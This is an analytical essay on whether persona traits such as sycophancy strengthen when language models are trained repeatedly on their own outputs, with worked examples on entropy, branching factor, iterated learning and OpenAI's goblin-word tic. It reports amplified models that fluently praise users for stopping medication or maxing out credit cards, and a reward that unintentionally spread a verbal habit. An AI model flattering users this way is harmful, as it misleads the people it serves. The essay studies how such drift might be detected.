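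DPO caused subtler damage. Coherence scores fell only slightly in most runs, but in the examples that Roe and colleagues examined, the average sentence became much shorter by cycle 4. One bliss model answered in a string of short reassurances such as "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." Each sentence is grammatical, so a coherence judge could easily rate the answer highly even though the style has become very repetitive.

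In Roe and colleagues' sycophancy experiments, the amplified models wrote superficially fluent answers that praised people for stopping their medication or maxing out their credit cards. The phrasing was repetitive, but a user who saw only one answer might not notice. These results are a counterexample to the paper's claim that loss of coherence naturally deters amplification because users would notice the damage.

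Jin and colleagues' results also suggest that the trade-off between trait strength and coherence depends on the method. With average coherence at 75 or above, steering Qwen3-8B along a simple trait direction gave an "evil" score of 3.3, while their trained controller reached 71.5. A model can therefore express a strong harmful trait and still write readable text. They didn't train models recursively, so we can't infer from these results how often a training loop would produce such a model.

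### Branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, define the branching factor by treating text generation as a walk through a tree, in which each possible next token is a branch. Real trees are irregular, so they find the regular tree with the same total uncertainty:

B = exp(H(answer | prompt) / N)

B = exp(H/N), where H is the entropy of the whole answer in natural-log units and N is its length in tokens. If a model has 81 equally likely answers of four tokens each, B is the fourth root of 81, which is 3. This is the same entropy as choosing among three equally likely tokens at every step.

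Roe and colleagues estimated the branching factor from five answers per prompt, whereas Yang and colleagues used 50. In the continuing DPO runs for lucky, the branching factor rose in every run that amplified the trait. It then fell sharply after cycle 2 or 3 in three of these runs, the same three in which coherence broke down. All three used at least 120 pairs per cycle and a low β penalty.

Roe and colleagues conclude from the rise in branching factor that the trait was spreading through increasingly unpredictable answers and that the models weren't collapsing into a single way of writing. Their result is the most direct evidence available on whether a trait can strengthen without a loss of token-level variety, but the rise has at least two other possible explanations.

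Answer length also affects the average branching factor. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor usually falls as an answer goes on, because the earlier text narrows what can follow. Suppose it is 4 for the first 50 tokens of an answer and 1.5 after that. The average is then about 1.9 for a 200-token answer and 2.4 for a 100-token answer. If later generations gave shorter answers, the average would rise even if the model's uncertainty at each position stayed the same. Roe and colleagues report that sentences became shorter, but whole answers may not have. Comparing the same token positions in every generation would remove the effect of length.

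Alternatively, training may have undone some of the original model's narrowness. Yang and colleagues found that standard post-training divides an assistant's branching factor by two to five, and by up to ten at the start of an answer. Roe and colleagues started their DPO runs from such an assistant and pushed it away from its usual answers. Training towards any unfamiliar style, persona trait or not, might temporarily raise the branching factor. A control run that used DPO to teach a neutral style, such as writing in the past tense, would help separate the two effects.

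### Political bias in GPT-2

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, reached a more worrying conclusion about a different tendency, political leaning. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 US news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centre and right-leaning outlets. They then trained ten more generations, each on articles that the previous model had written by continuing the originals in blocks of 64 tokens. A separate classifier labelled each generated article as left, centre or right.

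Right-leaning articles made up 53.7% of generation 0's output, peaked at 67.6% in generation 6 and then levelled off. The share of centre articles stayed at around 35%, so most of the increase must have come at the expense of left-leaning articles, which made up only about 11% of generation 0's output and had almost disappeared by the peak. The rise in the right-leaning share therefore looks much like the loss of a rare category.

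The classifier may not be reliable on the later text. By generation 10, one article about immigration consisted mostly of the words "the president" repeated, and the classifier gave it a 58% probability of being right-leaning. The classifier was trained on real news articles, so there is no good reason to trust its score on text like this. Perplexity did not reveal the problem, because it fell as the articles became more repetitive.

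Wang and colleagues argue that bias amplification and model collapse (which they measure as falling text quality) have different causes. Keeping 10% of the real articles in each round protected quality, and right-leaning articles fell to 42% by generation 10. When they started from only centre articles, the same remedy protected quality, but the share of centre articles rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. The rise isn't very surprising, because all the real articles were from the centre. The output was moving closer to its human training data, and it's debatable whether that counts as amplification.

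They also compared changes in 9,216 neurons across 66 models. Changes in 3,243 neurons correlated with changes in bias, and changes in 1,033 correlated with changes in quality, with 389 neurons in both groups. They take this limited overlap as a sign that bias and quality have separate mechanisms. If the two groups were unrelated, we'd expect about 364 neurons in both by chance, which is consistent with their view. But these correlations can't show that any of the neurons caused the bias.

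Their simulation is meant to show that bias can grow without sampling error. A "pre-trained" distribution on the scale from 0 to 1 has a mean of 0.6, and the fine-tuning data has a mean of 0.5. In each round, they fit a new distribution to 100,000 samples, giving more weight to samples that are more probable under the current model. When the samples come from the model itself, weighting them by its own probabilities squares those probabilities, as a temperature of 0.5 does. For the distributions they chose, the mean should move from 0.571 at generation 0 to 0.591 two rounds later, while the variance falls by about two thirds. The simulation removes sampling error, but the distribution narrows much more than it shifts, so the results can't show that bias grows independently of the loss of variety.

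### Why the two studies disagree

The results of Wang and colleagues and of Roe and colleagues conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In Wang and colleagues' study, the share of right-leaning articles rose 13.9 percentage points from generation 0 to its peak, which would have fallen just short of Roe and colleagues' 15-point threshold. The scales aren't equivalent, since Wang and colleagues count articles and Roe and colleagues average ratings, but a moderate rise can count as "consistent amplification" in the first study and "maintenance" in the second.

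The origin of the tendency probably matters more. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-2's continuations were already 47% right-leaning, 48% centre and about 5% left-leaning. Roe and colleagues planted traits that the initial model mostly lacked, and they usually restarted each cycle from that model, so it had to learn the trait again from imperfect examples. Under these conditions, we expect a planted trait to fade and an existing tendency to persist or grow.

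Earlier theory agrees. According to Roe and colleagues, *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* proves that repeated training must amplify biases in a model's prior, the tendencies it has before it sees the new data. Proskurina and colleagues also studied a tendency already in the model, the link between gender and occupation, and report that it grew whether each round restarted from an earlier model or continued from the last one.

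Decoding is another likely cause of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues used deterministic generation, which always gives the same continuation for a given prompt, while Roe and colleagues sampled their DPO answers at a temperature of 0.8. If a model assigns slightly more probability to right-leaning wording and always outputs its most likely continuation, the next model is never trained on the alternatives. Wang and colleagues also don't state clearly whether each generation restarted from GPT-2 or continued from the previous model, which made a large difference in Roe and colleagues' DPO runs. Repeating the GPT-2 experiment with ordinary sampling and both kinds of starting weights would show how much of the disagreement is due to method.

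### Small datasets, single turns and one judge

Twelve questions is a small sample for detecting a 15-point change. Suppose a model's true average hasn't changed, but the measured change varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points. The average change over 12 questions then has a standard error of 8.7 points, and chance alone would produce a rise of 15 or more about 4% of the time at any one cycle. That is close to the 4.4% of document runs (12 of 270) that amplified. These runs are probably not all noise, because the real variation may be smaller and some cases reappeared when Roe and colleagues changed the batch size or learning rate. But 4.4% is still an imprecise estimate of the rate.

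GPT-4o-mini scored both the trait and the coherence of every answer. If it overrates fluent but repetitive text, both scores will be too high in the same runs, and the trade-off between them will look milder than it is. An easy way to check for this bias would be to compare its scores with human ratings of a few hundred answers, or with scores from another developer's model.

All the questions were single messages, so the experiments didn't test whether a trait builds up over a long conversation. A sycophantic model might disagree at first and give in when the user insists, and a test that stops after one answer would miss this. The training sets were also tiny by industry standards, with at most 1,000 generated examples per cycle in the main SFT runs.

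The DPO runs, which gave the most worrying results, used only Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They also relied on the assumption that users always prefer the newest model's answers to the original model's. Real users might like a little more warmth or optimism but object when it becomes excessive, and their preferences would then start to weaken the trait.

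## Whether diversity loss implies a sharper persona

Suppose that a model's answers have become less varied over several generations, and nobody has scored them for sycophancy. An argument with three premises suggests that the sycophancy has probably grown too:

1. Recursive training narrows a model's output.
2. Narrowing keeps what was common and removes what was rare.
3. The trait was common.

If all three are true, the trait takes up a larger share of later output. The argument is attractive because measuring diversity takes little compute and doesn't require a judge model.

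The first premise holds only under some conditions. Srivastava's GPT-2 models came to use words more evenly when trained on text sampled without truncation at a temperature of 1, and keeping the original human data limits the loss of variety from sampling. We don't need the premise if someone has measured a fall in diversity, but it has to be the right kind of diversity. When OPT-350M trained on its own summaries and stories, its phrasing and grammar narrowed while the diversity of meaning hardly changed. A fall in distinct-3 could likewise leave a model as agreeable as before.

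### Two answers at a low temperature

The second premise is easiest to test in a model with two possible answers, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't. Each generation learns its predecessor's output perfectly, and we sample the training text at a temperature of 0.8. For simplicity, we apply the temperature to whole answers, raising each answer's probability to the power 1/0.8 and rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1. Real samplers apply it to one token at a time, which can change the result.

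If the trait appears in a share p of the answers, its log-odds are L = ln(p / (1 − p)). Each generation multiplies them by 1/0.8, or 1.25:

L after n generations = 1.25ⁿ × L at the start

The table follows two traits, one that starts just above half and one that starts just below.

| Generation | Trait that starts at 60% | Trait that starts at 40% | Entropy in either case (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
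| 0 | 60% | 40% | 0.97 |
| 1 | 62% | 38% | 0.96 |
| 5 | 78% | 22% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 98% | 2% | 0.15 |

After ten generations, nearly all answers show the first trait and almost none show the second. Entropy falls from 0.97 to about 0.15 bits in both cases because it depends on how unequal the two shares are, not on which is larger. The same is true of Rényi entropy of every order. Someone who knew only the entropy could tell that one kind of answer had become dominant, but not which one.

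The example supports the second premise because a low temperature favours the majority every time. Pure resampling doesn't support it, because a trait's expected share stays constant.

### Common wording and common traits

The second premise can fail even at a low temperature when there are more than two answers. Sampling at a low temperature favours common token sequences, but people can express the same trait in many different sequences.

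Suppose 60% of a model's answers flatter the user, in 30 different wordings that each have a probability of 2%. The other 40% are all the same blunt sentence. If we again apply a temperature of 0.8 to whole answers, flattery falls from 60% to 41% after one generation and 22% after two, because the blunt sentence is 20 times as common as any single flattering one. Diversity loss can therefore make a model's most common trait rarer while making its most common answer more frequent.

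Sampling token by token can reverse this. If all the flattering answers start with the same word and diverge later, the first word is a 60/40 choice between flattery and bluntness, and flattery rises to 62%. If the flattering answers all start with different words, flattery falls to 41% as before. Whether flattery rises or falls therefore depends on where the wordings diverge, which a diversity score doesn't measure.

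A defender of the argument could reply that persona traits usually appear early in an answer and in stock phrases. There is some evidence for this with sycophancy, since the amplified models in Roe and colleagues' experiments relied on the praise template "You're not just X, you're Y". The reply seems less convincing for a trait like excessive caution, which a model can express through its recommendations rather than set phrases.

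### How common the trait was

The third premise is doubtful for many of the traits people most want to monitor. Before training on sycophantic examples, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored about 23 out of 100 for sycophancy and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct about 20. Both scored much lower for hopelessness. These scores are average ratings, not shares of answers, but they suggest that such traits often start out in a minority of answers. If narrowing favoured the majority of answers, it would tend to remove these traits.

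However, a trait that is rare overall can be common on particular prompts, and the model samples from a separate distribution of answers for each prompt. Suppose a model flatters in 55% of its answers to eight questions and in 10% of its answers to four others. Ten generations of training on its own answers, sampled at a temperature of 0.8, raise the first rate to 87% and reduce the second to almost zero. The overall rate rises from 40% to 58%.

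A different distribution gives the opposite result. If the model initially flatters in 90% of answers to four questions and 15% of answers to the other eight, the overall share again starts at 40% but falls to 33%. Both calculations assume that the model learns each question separately. In practice, training on flattering answers to one question would probably affect the model's answers to others.

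The third premise is therefore defensible if it means that the trait was common on most of the prompts used to measure it. But to establish that, a researcher has to score generation 0 for the trait on each prompt. Scoring later generations the same way then takes little extra work and removes the need to infer anything from diversity.

### Average score and spread

Even if the premises hold, "sharper" could mean a higher average trait score or more consistent scores, and either can change without the other. To see where a change in consistency comes from, we can split the variance of the scores:

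total variance = average variance within a prompt + variance of the prompt averages

A model answers two questions twice each, and a judge rates each answer for sycophancy from 0 to 100. The next table shows the ratings, with two possible later generations of the model in the second and third rows.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Mean | Variance within a prompt | Variance of prompt averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
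| Generation 0 | 20, 60 | 40, 80 | 50 | 400 | 100 |
| More consistent | 40, 40 | 60, 60 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| More sycophantic | 35, 75 | 55, 95 | 65 | 400 | 100 |

The more consistent model has lost all its variance within each prompt but kept its variance between prompts. The more sycophantic model has gained 15 points with no change in either variance.

A trait's mean score limits how much its scores can vary, because the scale is bounded. On a scale from 0 to 100, scores with a mean of m can't have a variance above m × (100 − m). The standard deviation can be as high as 50 when the mean is 50, but only about 22 when the mean is 95. A trait with a mean close to the maximum must therefore have closely bunched scores. Closely bunched scores don't imply a strong trait, though, since scores can bunch together at 10 as easily as at 90. A high trait score also doesn't require repetitive wording,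 because a model can, for example, flatter someone in many different ways.

Roe and colleagues' amplified models tended to lose coherence, but we can't infer from this how many incoherent models had amplified. Suppose that all 12 of the document runs that amplified became repetitive, and so did 60 of the other 258 (60 is an invented figure). Then only one in six repetitive runs would have amplified. That is well above the overall rate of 4.4%, so repetition would be a reason to check for the trait, but far from enough to conclude that it had grown.

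### A rare trait that people prefer

The discussion so far has assumed that nobody selects among the model's outputs. In practice, people rate answers, pick their favourite image from several, and share the text they like, and developers may train the next model on these preferred outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeated training on outputs selected by a reward model maximises the expected reward. This kind of selection can strengthen a trait even if it was rare to begin with.

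Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, build on this result. In their model, a user sees K candidate outputs and keeps one, choosing output x with probability proportional to e^(c × r(x)). Here r(x) is how well the output matches the user's preferences, and c is how strongly the user acts on them. When K is very large, the next generation gives x the probability

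p_next(x) = p(x) × e^(c × r(x)) / average of e^(c × r)

If all answers that show the trait get the same reward and all other answers get the same lower reward, each generation multiplies the odds of the trait by the same factor. The table shows how the share of answers with the trait grows from 5% when this factor is 2.

| Generation | Share of answers with the trait | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
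| 0 | 5% | 0.29 |
| 2 | 17% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 46% | 0.99 |
| 6 | 77% | 0.78 |
| 8 | 93% | 0.36 |

Diversity rises at first because the trait adds a second common kind of answer. It starts to fall only after more than 50% of answers show the trait, so someone watching for a fall would get no warning before then. Someone who compared only generations 0 and 8 would see entropy rise slightly, from 0.29 to 0.36 bits, even though the trait had gone from rare to nearly universal.

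The number of candidates affects the speed. If users see only two answers at a time and prefer the one with the trait by two to one, the trait's share takes 17 generations instead of eight to reach 93%. Entropy still rises and then falls.

Mixing in human text limits the trait but doesn't restore the original level of diversity. Suppose the odds still double through selection, but 10% of each generation's training data is human text that shows the trait 5% of the time. The trait then levels off at about 81% of answers. If half the data is human text, it levels off at about 17%. Entropy settles at about 0.70 bits in the first case and 0.66 in the second, more than twice its starting value in both. A developer who monitored only diversity would see a similar, apparently healthy figure in either case.

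Selection also doesn't have to end in a single repeated answer. Wei and colleagues prove that, with fixed preferences and no human data, the distribution stops changing once all remaining outputs have the same reward. If users reward only flattery, every answer will eventually be flattering, but the answers can still differ in subject, vocabulary and opinion.

The best defence of the second premise is that people may learn to like whatever they see often. Wei and colleagues model this by letting users' preferences drift towards the average features of the model's output. An output then gains an advantage just by being common, and the model and its users can keep each other fixed on one kind of output. However, the theorem that guarantees this applies only when the winning output starts with more than 75% of the probability and users' preferences are already close to it, so it doesn't show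 that a small initial lead is enough.

Entropy rises and then falls in this example, much like the branching factor in Roe and colleagues' DPO runs, which rose along with the trait and later dropped in the runs that lost coherence. But a choice between two kinds of answer adds at most one bit to the entropy of a whole answer. For a 200-token answer, one bit would raise the branching factor by only about 0.35%. If the rise in those runs was much larger, something else must have made the individual answers less predictable.

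### Ren and colleagues on iterated learning

The strongest theoretical argument that narrowing and amplification are linked comes from research on how human languages change. In iterated learning, each person learns a language from the previous learner's sentences, then produces sentences for the next learner. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* explains that this process can turn a weak preference in individual learners into a nearly universal feature of languages.

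Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, apply the idea to language models. They treat each generation as a Bayesian learner, which starts with a prior P₀(h), its initial degree of belief in each hypothesis h. A hypothesis might be that good answers are long, or that they agree with the user. After reading its predecessor's output, the learner updates its beliefs:

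P(h | data) ∝ P(data | h) × P₀(h)

Each learner picks the most probable hypothesis and writes new data based on it, and the next learner starts from the same prior. In an optional interaction phase, a task or filter rules out some of the hypotheses.

Ren and colleagues prove that, after enough generations, the learners put all their belief in one hypothesis, a peak of the prior among those the filter allows. A habit that the model initially favours only slightly can therefore drive out an alternative that is almost as probable. In this theory, the model loses diversity by amplifying its initial bias.

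Some of their experiments fit the theory well. In one, language models repeatedly inferred which of five objects turned on a light and wrote new examples for the next round. The entropy of the models' beliefs about the 243 possible rules fell almost to zero. In another, Llama-2-7B went through several rounds of DPO on its own answers, with another model choosing the most helpful ones. The answers became steadily longer, but telling the model that chose them to prefer concise answers limited the growth.

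However, the theory doesn't support the argument exactly as stated, because the trait that grows is the one the model's prior favours, which may not be the one most common in the starting text. Ren and colleagues had a model invent acronyms, which it tends to make from everyday words. Only four of the 20 starting examples used everyday words, but about 94% of the later ones did, because the model's prior already favoured them. To predict which trait will grow, we would need to know that prior.

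The proof also makes several assumptions:

- All generations share the same prior.
- Each learner updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.
- Each learner picks the single most probable hypothesis.
- Each generation writes enough data to represent its hypothesis well.
- The filter accepts or rejects each hypothesis outright.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that real training methods break some of these assumptions, but they argue that the general trend survives. For instance, they still found amplification when different models took turns in the chain. But the result depends heavily on the third assumption. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes an earlier result that when Bayesian learners draw a hypothesis at random according to its probability, the chain settles into the prior itself, not its peak. A hypothesis with a prior of 60%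 is then drawn 60% of the time in the long run, so the chain doesn't amplify it.

A small example shows how much this matters. Each learner believes its predecessor was either a flatterer, who flatters in 70% of answers, or a critic, who flatters in 30%. The prior probability of a flatterer is 60%. Each learner sees two of its predecessor's answers and then behaves like whichever type it settles on.

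A learner that picks the more probable type becomes a critic only if neither answer is flattering. This happens 9% of the time when the learner trains on a flatterer's answers and 49% of the time when it trains on a critic's, so a critic's successor becomes a flatterer 51% of the time. In the long run, 0.51 / (0.51 + 0.09), or 85%, of learners are flatterers. If learners instead draw their type at random from their updated beliefs, the share is 60%.

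Even picking doesn't always amplify the prior. With three answers per generation, the prior is too weak to outweigh a majority of critical answers, and the long-run share of flatterers is 50%, which is below the prior. Ren and colleagues' proof avoids such cases by assuming a sample large enough to approximate its average. But they point out that a very large sample slows the process, because the data then outweigh the prior and each learner ends up close to its predecessor.

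Supervised fine-tuning on text sampled at a temperature of 1 is more like drawing at random, while fine-tuning on text sampled at a very low temperature is more like picking. This may be another reason decoding settings matter so much in the experiments. Ren and colleagues argue that a model learning from examples in its prompt effectively picks a hypothesis even when it samples its answers, but their results varied between models. In one version of the light experiment, they biased the prompt towards the belief that one object was off. Without filtering, that belief prevailed in 70–90% of runs for three of the models but only 20% for Mixtral.

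Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested related predictions by fine-tuning Llama 2 and Mistral models on their own output for ten generations. One of their measures was compositionality, or how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. It rose to a peak of 0.47 at generation 3, then fell to 0.31 by generation 10. When they started from artificially regular text, it rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33.

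Compositionality is a property of language rather than a persona trait, and the second of these rises is very small. Still, the results suggest that a loop which strengthens a feature at first may not keep doing so. Guo, Wu and Yiu could sustain compositionality only by keeping the 70% of passages that scored best on tests of comprehension and consistency. Keeping a random 70% didn't work, so the selection criterion mattered more than filtering itself, as in the theory.

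### The goblins in OpenAI's models

A commercial example shows that a habit can grow across model generations without a noticeable fall in diversity. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that its models increasingly used goblins and similar creatures in metaphors. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

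Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI traced them to "Nerdy", an optional personality whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

The instructions only partly explained this. During reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring ones more likely, OpenAI used a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. When the company compared outputs for the same tasks with and without the creature words, the reward gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

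OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. Training examples for later models also included model-written outputs, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with unusually many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. This creates a loop in which a reward makes a word more common, the word enters the fine-tuning data, and the next model learns to use it more.

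The reward began the process, so this case is closer to the example of a rare trait that selection favours than to pure self-imitation. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality but still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, which suggests that reusing outputs mattered too. However, GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the reward may also have influenced it. OpenAI doesn't report an experiment that removed only the reward or only the reused outputs, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

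Such a tic would barely change a diversity score for the whole corpus. OpenAI gives no base rate, but suppose "goblin" originally made up one word in a million. A rise of 175% takes it to 2.75 per million. If the word distribution has an entropy of about 10 bits, this would raise the entropy by roughly 0.00002 bits, because a rare word has become less rare. Chance alone moved the entropy of Srivastava's 13,000-word samples by up to thousands of times as much. A sample of that length would have a 1.3% chance of containing "goblin" before the rise and 3.5% after it.

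Counting the word directly would easily reveal the change, since "goblin" would appear about 100 times in 100 million words before and about 275 times after. But it is hard to know which word to count, and OpenAI included these two only because a safety researcher had happened to notice them.

The case also shows why a tic and a trait need separate measurements. OpenAI reports how often the words appeared but not how playful the answers were overall. The models may have become more playful, or they may have stayed as playful as before but used one kind of metaphor more often.

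### Reading the measures together

No single measure is enough to tell whether a persona has become sharper, so a study should report five for each generation: the mean of the trait score, its spread, within-prompt diversity, across-prompt diversity and human-text perplexity. The next table gives the most likely interpretation of several combinations of changes in these measures, assuming that every change is larger than those in the untrained and human-text controls.

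| Trait mean | Trait spread | Within-prompt diversity | Across-prompt diversity | Human-text perplexity | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Steady | Steady | Steady | Steady | The trait has grown without any general narrowing |
| Steady | Down | Down | Steady | Steady | Answers to each prompt are more uniform, but their average character is the same |
| Down | Down | Down | Steady | Steady | The trait was in the minority and has faded as the answers converged |
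| Up | Down | Down | Steady | Steady | The trait was in the majority and has taken over, or selection has nearly finished favouring it |
| Up | Up | Up | Steady | Steady | A rare trait is spreading |
| Up | Down | Down | Down | Up | The text has deteriorated, and the judge may be giving high scores to repetition |
| Steady | Steady | Up | Up | Up | The output is becoming erratic |
| Steady | Steady | Steady | Down | Steady | The answers depend less on the question |

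The spread should be split into within-prompt and between-prompt parts where possible. In the row for a rare trait that is spreading, a rise in the within-prompt part would mean that the model sometimes shows the trait on any given question, while a rise in the between-prompt part would mean that it now shows the trait consistently on certain questions and not on others.

Human-text perplexity is the hardest of the five to interpret. If training gives a model a mystical tone, the model will probably predict Wikipedia less well even if it still writes coherently. A rise in perplexity is more worrying if it also appears on human text in a similar style, or if samples of the output have obvious faults.

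Perplexity must also be measured on text that people wrote. Proskurina and colleagues measured it on each round's own training data, which was model-written after the first stage. Over five rounds, perplexity fell from 16.1 to 10.6 when the model continued the openings of human biographies, and to 11.3 when it wrote new biographies from examples. Despite these similar falls, the outcomes for bias differed, with the gender gap ending well above its starting level in the first case and close to it in the second. Proskurina and colleagues describe the falling perplexity as an improvement, but text also becomes easier to predict as it becomes more uniform.

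All five measures need enough answers to detect a small change. In the example where the odds of a trait double, the trait's share rises from 5% to 9.5% in the first generation. A researcher would need about 500 independent answers from each generation to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance threshold. Asking 12 questions 42 times each would produce about 500 answers, but answers to the same question tend to be similar, so adding new questions would help more than repeating the same ones.
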